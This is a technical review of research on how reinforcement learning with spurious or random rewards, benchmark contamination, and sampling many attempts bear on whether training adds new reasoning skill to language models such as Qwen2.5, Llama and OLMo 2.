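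The detector of previously seen problems lost 14 points under GRPO with clipping but only 2 without it. Clipping therefore seems to make seen and unseen problems look more alike.

The partial-prompt approach has a similar weakness. When Wang, Li and colleagues contaminated models that already reasoned at length, a detector of this type, which checks whether a model can reproduce the text word for word, scored between 50% and 57%. A reasoning model may therefore have seen MATH-500 even if it can't complete any of the problems, although a model that completes half of them almost certainly has.

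Newer detectors look for leaks that happen during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing detectors perform close to random guessing on such leaks. Its method, Self-Critique, looks for signs that the model has settled on one narrow line of reasoning for a problem, and improves detection by up to 30%.

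*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead examines a model's internal layers. The method blanks out key information in a problem and compares the resulting shift in the model's internal representation with the shift when similar problems are changed the same way. Problems from the training set produced larger shifts. The best AUROC was 80%, on the model LIMR, and with false alarms limited to 5%, the method caught 46% of the leaked problems. These figures come from 60 problems per model. The clean problems were all from AIME 2026 and the leaked ones from the model's own training set, so the method may partly detect differences between the two sources. It also addresses leaks during reinforcement learning, whereas the suspicion about Qwen2.5-Math concerns pretraining.

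### What this means for s1 and LIMO

The thousand training examples probably didn't leak test problems, at least for s1, whose team removed questions that overlapped with the tests. The starting model is the greater concern, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct came out after AIME 2024 and belongs to a family of models trained on many MATH problems. Fine-tuning could have made memorized material easier to retrieve, as it did in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment.

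No one seems to have published a contamination audit of s1, LIMO or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The closest evidence is a test by Wu and colleagues, who gave a smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, only the first 60% of each problem's text. It answered 31.2% of MATH-500 correctly, about twice the rate of the instruction-tuned Llama, and none of the AIME 2024 problems. Gains on MATH-500 are therefore suspect for this family, and gains on AIME 2024 less so, though a larger model may have memorised more.

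AIME 2025 is a cleaner check because it took place after Qwen2.5's release. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* makes the same distinction, treating AIME 2024 as possibly present in pretraining data and AIME 2025 as unlikely to be. The table compares the gains on the two contests. The figures for LIMO and s1.1 come from Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-measured scores. Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the other two models on reasoning examples with no test problems.

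| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LIMO | +42.1 | +33.3 |
| s1.1 | +45.6 | +36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, clean examples | +12.7 | +22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, clean examples | +14.2 | +16.7 |

LIMO and s1.1 keep about four-fifths of their gains on the newer paper. Leaked problems could explain the missing fifth, but so could difficulty, since two sets of 30 problems can easily differ by ten points for a given model. The two smaller models gained more on the newer paper than on the older one. Before training, the 32-billion-parameter model also scored nearly the same on both papers, so it wasn't drawing on many remembered answers at that point.

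Deliberately adding half of each test to the training examples raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by a further 9.2 points on AIME 2024 and 6.8 on AIME 2025. As a rough guess, leaking the full tests would double those gains to about 18 and 14 points, less than half of what LIMO and s1.1 gained.

So memorization can't explain most of the improvement of s1.1 and LIMO on AIME, which sets them apart from the models trained on random rewards. On Minerva, where Wu and colleagues found almost no trace of leakage, s1.1 and LIMO gained only five or six points. Longer reasoning may help less there because Minerva's problems depend more on specific knowledge than AIME's do.

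## Other model families and earlier training checkpoints

Almost all the gains from spurious rewards described so far came from Qwen2.5-Math models. If random rewards bring out skill that language models generally gain in pretraining, they should also help models from other developers. Shao and colleagues tested this by training eight more models with the same five rewards. These were two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, two versions of OLMo 2, and four Llama models from Meta.

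### Eight more models

On MATH-500 and the AMC, both general Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Both OLMo 2 models stayed roughly flat with spurious rewards and made large gains only with correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only when the reward carried information about the answers. Every reward other than ground truth failed on at least one model outside the Qwen2.5 family, and some lowered the score. Smaller models were also less likely to gain from random rewards. The team guesses that larger models retain more from pretraining, so training can bring out more.

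If the team is right that GRPO strengthens a model's common habits, those habits should explain the differences between families. The table shows how seven models answered MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning. The last column gives each model's score when the researchers made every answer begin with the sentence about solving the problem in Python.

| Model | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy in prose | Overall score | Score with the Python opening |
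|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | – | 3.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT (instruction-tuned) | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% | 8.2% |

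Qwen models evidently do not all reason well in code. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in nearly all its answers, but its few prose answers were right more often. When it trained on correct, majority-vote or incorrect rewards, it stopped writing code, and 94% of its gain came from problems on which it switched to prose. Qwen2.5-Math improved by switching from prose to code. Random rewards should mostly strengthen a model's more common habit, which for Qwen2.5-7B was code. This is consistent with its lack of a clear gain from random rewards.

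OLMo2-7B-SFT had a similar problem. Training with the format reward or the incorrect reward lowered its score, but adding a ban on the word "python" to the same rewards turned the losses into gains of 8.9 and 5.5 points. So at least one OLMo model had a little unused skill, which training brought out once the reward penalised mentioning Python. Only ten of its 500 answers contained no code, and four of those were right, so the estimate of its accuracy in prose is very rough.

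Shao and colleagues also trained all ten models on the sail problem alone and, separately, with test-time reinforcement learning. In this second method, by Zuo and colleagues, a model trains on the test questions without the answer key and is rewarded for whichever answer it currently gives most often. Both methods worked as well as correct rewards on the Qwen models, but with few exceptions they did not improve the other models.

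These reruns are weaker evidence than they seem that the methods fail on other model families. The team used the published settings for test-time training without searching for better ones for the new models. For one-example training, it used the sail problem for every model, although Wang and colleagues had chosen that problem by observing a Qwen model's training. Even on Qwen2.5-7B, the rerun of one-example training reached only 54.8% on MATH-500, while Wang and colleagues' own trained model scored 71.2% on the same test. Since the rerun fell about 16 points short on a model for which the method works, the same setup may also have missed gains on Llama.

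### Gains in models that already reason

*Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models, and concludes that the effect isn't tied to any single model. The models were QwQ-32B and a distilled Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's solutions. So both had learned to reason at length before the experiment, unlike the Llama models that did not improve in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

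Neither QwQ-32B nor the distilled model is a clean control. Qwen's own developers built QwQ-32B on a Qwen2.5 model, so it shares the ancestry that first raised the suspicion of contamination. The distilled model's training solutions may well have covered problems from MATH, a popular source for such data. Its gains were also fragile and collapsed in the unclipped run.

The results still weaken the idea that a model's family decides the outcome. An ordinary Llama model and a distilled one share an architecture and most of their pretraining, so the difference in their results probably comes from what the distilled model learned afterwards. This explanation agrees with Chen and colleagues' informal argument that random rewards help models that are already often right. But it is hard to reconcile with Shao and colleagues' finding that models that had been through reinforcement learning, as QwQ-32B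 had, gained almost nothing from any reward.

### Skill at the task, measured beforehand

If prior skill is what matters, it should be possible to measure the skill first and then predict which models will gain. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tried this. (This is Haoze Wu's group. Mingqi Wu's group wrote *Reasoning or Memorization?*.) They call a model's prior skill at a task "model-task alignment" and measure it by pass@k. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are right, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes a right one is

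pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three right answers out of 16, pass@8 is 90%, although a single attempt succeeds only 19% of the time. The score for a test is the average over its problems.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on mathematics problems or logic puzzles. They tested the models on mathematics and on sets of logic problems, including KOR-Bench, whose five parts use made-up rules so that a model can't rely on facts it has learned. Its Operation part defines new mathematical operators, and its Counterfactual part asks about worlds with invented facts.

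To check whether test questions had leaked into the training data, the researchers repeated the test of giving a model the first 60% of each question. Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 questions and 33.7% of the AMC questions word for word, but none of the Operation questions. The researchers then had three groups of model and task: skilled but possibly contaminated, skilled and uncontaminated, and unskilled and uncontaminated.

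| Model and test | Before training | Correct reward | Random | Incorrect | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Skilled, possibly contaminated* | | | | | |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 14.2% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| *Skilled, clean* | | | | | |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | 17.2% | 79.6% | 30.8% | 12.8% | 21.6% |
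| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama, Counterfactual | 86.4% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 83.2% | 85.6% |
| *Unskilled, clean* | | | | | |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Logic | 8.0% | 46.4% | 6.8% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen, BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 45.2% | 62.7% | 32.7% | 30.3% | 44.4% |

Correct rewards raised both models' scores on all 11 tests. On the Operation questions, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 26 points and incorrect rewards by 34. There was no sign that Qwen had seen these questions before, so spurious rewards can produce a large gain without leaked test problems. All three spurious rewards also raised Llama's score on these questions, by 8 to 10 points. With 250 questions (the scores move in steps of 0.4 points), each of Llama's gains is about two standard errors.

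The Counterfactual questions support the claim less well. Llama had almost no room to improve, and the incorrect reward lowered both models' scores. The division of tasks into skilled and unskilled is also open to question. In one attempt per problem, Qwen solved 45.2% of BBH, classed as unskilled, and 17.2% of the Counterfactual questions, classed as skilled. The groups are based on pass@k, which can rank tasks differently, but they then depend heavily on the chosen cutoff. SynLogic, a set of synthetic puzzles, is an exception in the unskilled group, as random rewards raised Qwen's score on it from 1.5% to 10.2%.

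Haoze Wu and colleagues report that test-time training and one-example training both work mainly on tasks the model can already do, and fail on unfamiliar tasks where ordinary reinforcement learning still succeeds. A single example did generally help with the kind of task it came from.

Their finding may also explain why random rewards failed on freshly generated arithmetic in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, if Qwen2.5-Math was simply bad at calculations of five or ten exact steps. The hidden-skill explanation also requires high pass@k before training. The evidence is still thin because it covers two models, and they differ in more than skill, since one is a base model and the other is instruction-tuned.

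### One model at 37 points in its training

Model families differ in many ways at once. Mao and colleagues instead followed a single model, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, through 25 checkpoints from pretraining and 12 from mid-training, so its size and architecture stayed the same while its training varied.

The experiment used 1,000 arithmetic word problems generated from templates, such as calculating a customer's change after buying three items at $8, with 200 held out for testing. Each training run used 500 questions. The model wrote four answers to each question and was updated once using their rewards. Every checkpoint went through four runs with correct rewards and eight with rewards decided by coin toss. The coin-toss runs also had a small extra term in the training formula, so the reward wasn't the only difference between the two kinds of run.

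The results fall into three stages, which the paper names dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught):

- After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward helped. The average gains were about half a point.
- At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised the average score from 2.5% to 82.0%. Coin tosses raised it only to 6.8%.
- After five billion further tokens of mid-training, correct rewards took the score to 99.4%, and coin tosses raised it from 13.5% to 40.3%.

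The third stage began suddenly, within five billion tokens, or about a thousandth of the model's training data up to that point. The mid-training mixture contains worked school problems much like the test questions, including the training problems of GSM8K. Plausibly, pretraining had supplied the arithmetic, and mid-training added a way of answering that random updates could strengthen. However, the learning-rate schedule changed at the same point, so the data may not be the whole cause.

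The researchers generated the problems themselves, so the model can hardly have memorised the answers, and the recall circuit that *Spurious Rewards Paradox* describes in Qwen can't explain these gains. The model had practised this type of problem, but Mao and colleagues consider that part of the skill they want to measure.

The timing differed between tasks and models. In one test, the model read invented facts about who teaches whom and who lives where, and had to say where someone's teacher lives. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards already brought it to 97.5% on these questions, while its best score on arithmetic was 8.5%. SmolLM2, a smaller model from another developer, did not reach the third stage at any of its four checkpoints. OLMo 3 reached it late in mid-training, when random rewards raised its average arithmetic score from 30.0% to 47.7%.

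### Average runs and best runs

The third stage looks much less impressive across all of mid-training. This table gives OLMo 2's results on arithmetic with coin-toss rewards, with eight runs per checkpoint.

| Tokens of mid-training | Score before | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 13.5% | +26.8 | 77.5% |
| 9 billion | 19.0% | +3.6 | 78.0% |
| 13 billion | 19.0% | −11.8 | 20.0% |
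| 17 billion | 19.5% | −8.3 | 28.5% |
| 21 billion | 26.0% | +13.3 | 89.5% |
| 26 billion | 23.5% | −8.8 | 32.5% |
| 30 billion | 15.5% | +1.0 | 51.5% |
| 34 billion | 14.5% | +9.4 | 40.5% |
| 38 billion | 21.0% | +1.5 | 82.0% |
| 42 billion | 11.5% | +20.4 | 81.5% |
| 47 billion | 18.5% | +3.4 | 67.5% |
| 50 billion | 20.5% | −6.7 | 23.5% |

The average gain over the 12 checkpoints is 3.7 points, while the best run of each eight gained 37.5 points on average. The best runs alone therefore overstate how reliably random rewards improve this model's arithmetic. Of the 96 runs, 22 gained more than ten points, and many others got worse. On the questions about invented facts, the best runs reached up to 81%, but the average fell at all four mid-training checkpoints tested, by between 7 and 37 points.

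Gains often didn't last. Of the 96 arithmetic runs, 35 scored at least 50% at one of the regular evaluations, but only 15 of them still did at the end. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave correct rewards for the first 50 steps and used coin tosses for the other 450. Two of the five runs reached 78.5% and 90.5% early on, then ended at 1.0% and 3.0%. A model would behave this way if random updates changed it without favouring correct answers.

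The table also helps reconcile these results with Shao and colleagues' finding that spurious rewards do not improve OLMo 2. The last checkpoint is presumably the closest to the finished base model they trained, and none of its eight runs gained more than ten points. In a larger set of 32 runs from that checkpoint, three did.

The results depend heavily on how the checker reads an answer. All 15 runs that ended at or above 50% scored below 50% under a stricter checker that required the answer on a separate marked line, as instructed, and 11 of them scored zero. These runs were getting more numbers right while ignoring the requested format. Some checkpoints also answer the question and then invent another one, and the looser checker may take its number from the invented question.

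### The same answers and the same coin tosses

According to the theory in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, random rewards do less harm to a model whose answers are mostly right. Mao and colleagues tested whether only the answers matter. They took the checkpoint at the end of pretraining and the one five billion tokens into mid-training, had each write answers to 500 questions, and trained both checkpoints on both sets. Within each set, both checkpoints got the same answers and the same random rewards. They ran each combination 16 times, without clipping.

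| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers, so the gain depends on something about the model being trained, not only on the quality of the answers. The run that reached 80% trained on answers from a model that almost never solved the problems. It also used no clipping, which is further evidence that clipping isn't necessary for a gain.

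The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only one of the researchers' six preplanned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that comparison, the later checkpoint changed more, in either direction, when both checkpoints learned from the earlier checkpoint's answers. The evidence that the later checkpoint improved more often is only suggestive.

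A second scoring rule, also planned in advance, ignored everything after the model began a new question. Under this rule the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%, the reverse of the original order. The earlier checkpoint could evidently do a good deal of arithmetic, and its original score of 2.5% mostly reflected its failure to stop. After training with coin-toss rewards, its average fell to between 21% and 29%, while the later checkpoint's rose to between 38% and 39%. The two checkpoints still responded differently to random rewards under this rule, but the earlier one can't be described as a model that couldn't yet solve the problems. Part of its jump to 82.0% with correct rewards may have come from learning when to stop.

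### Questions made of nothing

Mao and colleagues tried five kinds of training question on the last mid-training checkpoint, which started at 20.5%, always with coin-toss rewards. Judged by the best of 32 runs, questions made of random tokens helped only when they came with the usual maths instruction. The full results are less favourable than those from the best run.

| Training questions | Runs | Average final score | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or below | Best run |
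|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arithmetic problems | 32 | 14.0% | 3 | 15 | 78.0% |
| The same problems with their words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 2 | 6 | 55.5% |
| Unrelated quiz questions without numbers | 16 | 23.3% | 2 | 1 | 86.5% |
| Random tokens after the maths instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 4 | 8 | 68.5% |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 0 | 0 | 23.0% |

Half of the random-token runs with the instruction moved more than ten points up or down, compared with none of the runs without it, and that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the difference in gains alone, four against none, could easily be luck, and the average with the instruction ended below the starting score. The experiment therefore shows that the instruction makes the model's math scores change more under random updates, but it is little evidence about whether they change for the better. The two kinds of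 random text also differed slightly, because the researchers had removed digits and words such as "solve" and "answer" from the version without an instruction.

The same test on two other base models helps show whether the effect is specific to Qwen. With the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B ended between 0% and 91.5%, and four of its eight runs gained more than ten points from a starting score of about 44%. Llama-3.1-8B started at 25.5%. One of its eight runs reached 64%, three collapsed, and the average fell to 16.6%. Random rewards can therefore produce a large gain in an ordinary Llama model, but rarely do.

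The effect of random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math also depends on the training questions. Clay and colleagues, whose 2026 study Mao and colleagues discuss, found that random rewards improved the model when it trained on mathematics. When it trained on general chat requests, its MATH score barely changed and its AMC score fell.

### Reachability

Mao and colleagues propose to use random rewards as a measuring instrument. The quantity they want to measure is reachability, meaning how far a model can improve from its current state under stated limits on the training:

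Reach_B(θ₀) = sup over A in 𝔄 of E[ J(A_B(θ₀)) ]

Here θ₀ is the starting model, and 𝔄 is the family of training procedures that the experimenter allows. A_B(θ₀) is the model that procedure A produces with training budget B, and J is its test score. E averages over the random choices made in training, and sup takes the highest average across the procedures in 𝔄. If the rewards can depend on the answer key, training can teach the task, and a high score is weaker evidence about the starting model. The researchers therefore allow only procedures that don't use the key.

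Their proof that coin tosses meet this condition is short. Imagine running the same training twice from the same model, with the same questions and the same random draws, but with two different answer keys. In the first step the model writes the same answers in both runs, because it is the same model with the same draws. The coin tosses are the same, so the update is the same, and the second step begins from identical models again. The two runs stay identical to the end, which means that the finished model can't depend on which key was right. In the notation of information theory,

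I(R ; C | H, X) = 0

where R is the reward, C is whether the answer was correct, H is everything that happened earlier in training and X is the question.

The proof covers only the reward. A model can still learn from the wording of the questions and from its own answers, so the result doesn't show that the whole skill was there at the start. Before the main experiments, the researchers also did 1,224 exploratory runs to choose the learning rate and one other setting, and they judged those runs by their scores. The answer key therefore helped determine the settings for all the later runs, although it had no influence during any of them.

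Choosing the best run reintroduces the correct answers more directly, because identifying the best of eight runs requires marking their test answers. Mao and colleagues calculate that a choice among N finished models adds at most log₂ N bits of information, which is three bits for eight runs and five for 32. They warn that even a few bits can make a large difference to the score, since one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one.

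By their own definition, then, the average run rather than the best run estimates reachability. An average below the starting score isn't informative either. Stopping before the first update doesn't use the answer key, so a model's reachable score can't be lower than its starting score.

When one run in eight from a mid-training checkpoint reaches 89.5% on new problems, most of the skill must already have been in the model, or very close to it. Choosing the best of eight runs supplies only three bits of information, far too few to teach a model arithmetic, and 500 random updates are very unlikely to build the skill by accident. None of the 200 coin-toss runs from pretraining checkpoints ended at 50% or more. The best run is therefore a reasonable test of whether a skill exists, provided that the experimenter chooses it on one set of questions and reports its score on another. It is a poor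 predictor of how random rewards will affect the next model someone trains.

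## What untrained models solve with many attempts, and what longer training adds

Training on random rewards tests for hidden skill by changing a model's parameters. A more direct test is to have the untrained model try each problem many times. "Untrained" here means pretrained but not yet put through the reinforcement learning or fine-tuning under study. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will solve it at least once in 64 attempts with probability 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. If training then raises its success rate on that problem to 50%, it has made the model more reliable at something it could already do.

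### Lucky answers

The test has a weakness on AIME because a blind guess is right one time in a thousand, which gives a 6% chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts and a 23% chance in 256. A success rate of about one in a thousand is therefore no evidence of skill, however many attempts it is based on. Lucky answers may be more common than these figures imply, because models tend to guess numbers that a plausible calculation would produce.

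A model can also reach the right answer with wrong working, or with none. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a geometry problem that requires several steps with angles and parallel lines. The model wrote only the boxed answer, 40, and the checker rewarded it because it was correct. This can also happen during training, where GRPO then makes such replies more common. When the researchers trained a model on one very hard problem at a time, some runs improved its test scores, but many sharply lowered them, sometimes below the untrained model's.

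Researchers can guard against lucky guesses by reading the model's working, or by using tasks that are hard to pass by chance, such as programming problems whose checker runs the code on many inputs.

### Where untrained models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared released models trained by RLVR, mainly Qwen2.5 and Llama, with their base models. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt, with no worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem on six mathematics tests. The trained models were well ahead on a single attempt, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and often passed them. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

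The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, with correct rewards, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, one attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
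| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training more than doubled the one-attempt score on both tests. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts hardly changed on MATH-500 and fell by five points on Omni-MATH. After 150 steps, the trained model was slightly ahead on MATH-500 even with 256 attempts, so the paper's claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones when given many attempts is a little too strong. Still, the table clearly shows that most of the gain was in reliability.

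Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, suppose a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Its average score is 5.5% with one attempt and 96% with 256. If training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, the one-attempt average rises to 45% and the 256-attempt average falls to 50%. Ordinary RLVR maximises the average reward, so it can easily lead to this trade-off.

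On AIME 2024, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. These totals alone show little about skill, because blind guessing with 1,024 attempts per problem would be expected to solve about 19. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the 12 problems that the model could sometimes get right without any working, and the curves kept the same shape. They also read the answers to the hardest problems that the models solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The untrained model had solved seven of these. Excluding one unclear case, they found at least one sound solution for five of the other six, compared with four of six for the trained model. On GSM8K's hardest problems, they found at least one for 24 of 25 with the untrained model and 23 of 25 with the trained one.

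These checks were probably lenient. The paper prints two of the untrained model's successful AIME answers as examples of strong reasoning. In one, about a town of 900 residents who own various combinations of four things, the model twice reaches an impossible equation, rejects it and starts again, which is the kind of checking that people often credit to reinforcement learning. Its third try uses the right method and arrives at the right answer, 73. But it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel exactly, which could be luck or memory, because the problem was public months before Qwen2.5 came out.

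Memorization is also a general concern with the MATH-500 results. Haoze Wu and colleagues found that this same model could complete the text of a fifth of the MATH-500 questions word for word, and a model that has memorized an answer can produce it once in 256 attempts without reasoning.

Both objections apply less to the results on programming problems. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern on three coding tests, including LiveCodeBench problems published between August 2024 and January 2025. In a sample of these problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

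Their broadest claim, that all the reasoning in the trained models' answers already exists in the base models, has weaker support. They found that the base model could predict the trained model's answers about as well as the base model's own more typical answers, but they tested only 16 answers to each of two problems. An answer can also be predictable word by word and still contain one decisive step that the base model would almost never take.

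By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces clearly beat the untrained model at every number of attempts. The result supports the view that traces from a stronger model can teach a model to do something it could not do before. This is relevant to s1 and LIMO, which also learned from such traces. However, DeepSeek used far more than a thousand traces, so the result doesn't show how much a thousand can add.

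### Problems that training fixed

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it took the most likely token at every step, and right afterwards. They then had the untrained model try each problem 64 times.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
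| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The untrained model solved all 29 problems. Guessing is unlikely to explain this, because the model was right on almost one attempt in four. These were ordinary school problems that it often got right but had happened to miss. The result is strong evidence that training didn't teach the model to solve them, but it doesn't extend to problems far beyond the model's ability.

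Most of the rest of the study concerns a general-purpose model of the same size, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into many separate features, each responding to something fairly specific. The features that training strengthened most were ones that respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

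They then added the strengthened features directly to the untrained model's activity, without training it. When answers counted only if they were in the required wrapper, its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. When format was ignored, the untrained model already scored 27.5%, and the trained model scored 30.8%. So in this short run, reinforcement learning mostly taught the model how to present its answers.

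Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. On GSM8K, they raised a base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% of its trained version. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%.

### Two tokens at the start of an answer

Writing the first two tokens of the model's answer and letting it continue is an even smaller intervention than giving it a worked example. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tried this on two base models in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, the tokens were "Alright" and a comma.

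| MATH-500, one attempt | No cue | Two-token cue | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 42% | 78% | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 87% | about the same as with the cue |

Like the placeholder prompts, the cue contains no mathematics and no instruction to reason. The researchers also found it without using any correct answers. They listed the 20 openings the model was most likely to produce on 30 training problems, sampled 16 continuations of each, and kept the opening whose final answers agreed most often. When they later tested 500 openings on Olmo-3-7B, the best was only 1.1 points better on MATH-500.

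Reinforcement learning made the same openings more likely, raising the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. The trained and untrained models' predictions differed most in the first two tokens and were similar after that when both were given the same text. When the researchers forced the cue throughout reinforcement learning, the training added little.

The cue lengthened Olmo's answers from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700. Length alone can't explain the gain, because some other openings doubled the length but led to lower scores than using no cue.

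Olmo's developers publish its training data, so the team could look for the source of the cue's effect. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the mid-training mixture. The team replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the mixture and repeated the mid-training. Before the edit, starting an answer with "Chicken" led the model to invent a story about chicken nuggets, and it scored 2.4% on MATH-500. Afterward, the same opening led it to solve the problem, and it scored 37.2%, close to the 38.3% for "Okay".

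This is some of the clearest evidence of hidden skill anywhere in this literature, and it also shows where some of the skill comes from. The mid-training data already contains long worked reasoning, so a "base model" of this kind has had much of the practice that s1 and LIMO supplied afterwards. The word "Okay" retrieves that practice. (It also worked to some extent before mid-training and after the edit, so mid-training isn't the only source.)

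The tests were MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. All five are older than the two models, so the cue could be helping partly by prompting them to recall problems they had already seen. The cue didn't help Qwen3-14B on HumanEval.

### The other decisions that training changes

On harder problems, the opening of a response matters less than *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* suggests. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared the trained and untrained versions on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They then ran both models side by side. At each step, if the two models' most likely next tokens were the same, the untrained model sampled the next token as usual. Otherwise, the program used the trained model's choice.

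The two models differed at about 4% of positions. The table shows how much of the gain came back under several conditions.

| Who writes the answer | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Untrained model, first word fixed as "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, plus the untrained model's own top choice wherever the two models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
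| Untrained model, plus the trained model's choice wherever they differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Untrained model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens recovered about 90% of the gain, and borrowing only the opening word recovered 35%. The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model, capped answers at 8,192 tokens where the other team allowed nearly 32,000, and did not search for the best opening.

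The mixed answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so borrowing 4% of them means about 250 borrowed tokens per answer. In the successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, three-quarters of the changes were ordinary differences of wording, and words like "Wait" and "Alright" made up about 2%. Inserting "Wait" mechanically made the untrained model much worse. It helped s1 a little, but s1 had already learned from traces in which such words come at sensible moments. Part of what training adds here seems to be a sense of when to stop and check.

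It is hard to say whether that counts as a new skill. With 256 attempts, the untrained model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the mixture 67.5%. The first two figures match what Yue and colleagues found, this time on newer models. The mixture's lead over the trained model is larger than chance would explain, but its lead over the untrained model could be luck. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created any reasoning the base model lacked, because no finite number of samples shows everything a model might write.

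### Why ordinary reinforcement learning rarely reaches further

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question when all its answers are wrong, so the problems furthest beyond its ability contribute the least to training. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 answers will contain at least one correct answer about 28% of the time. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, only about one group in 63 will contain a correct answer, and that answer may well be a guess.

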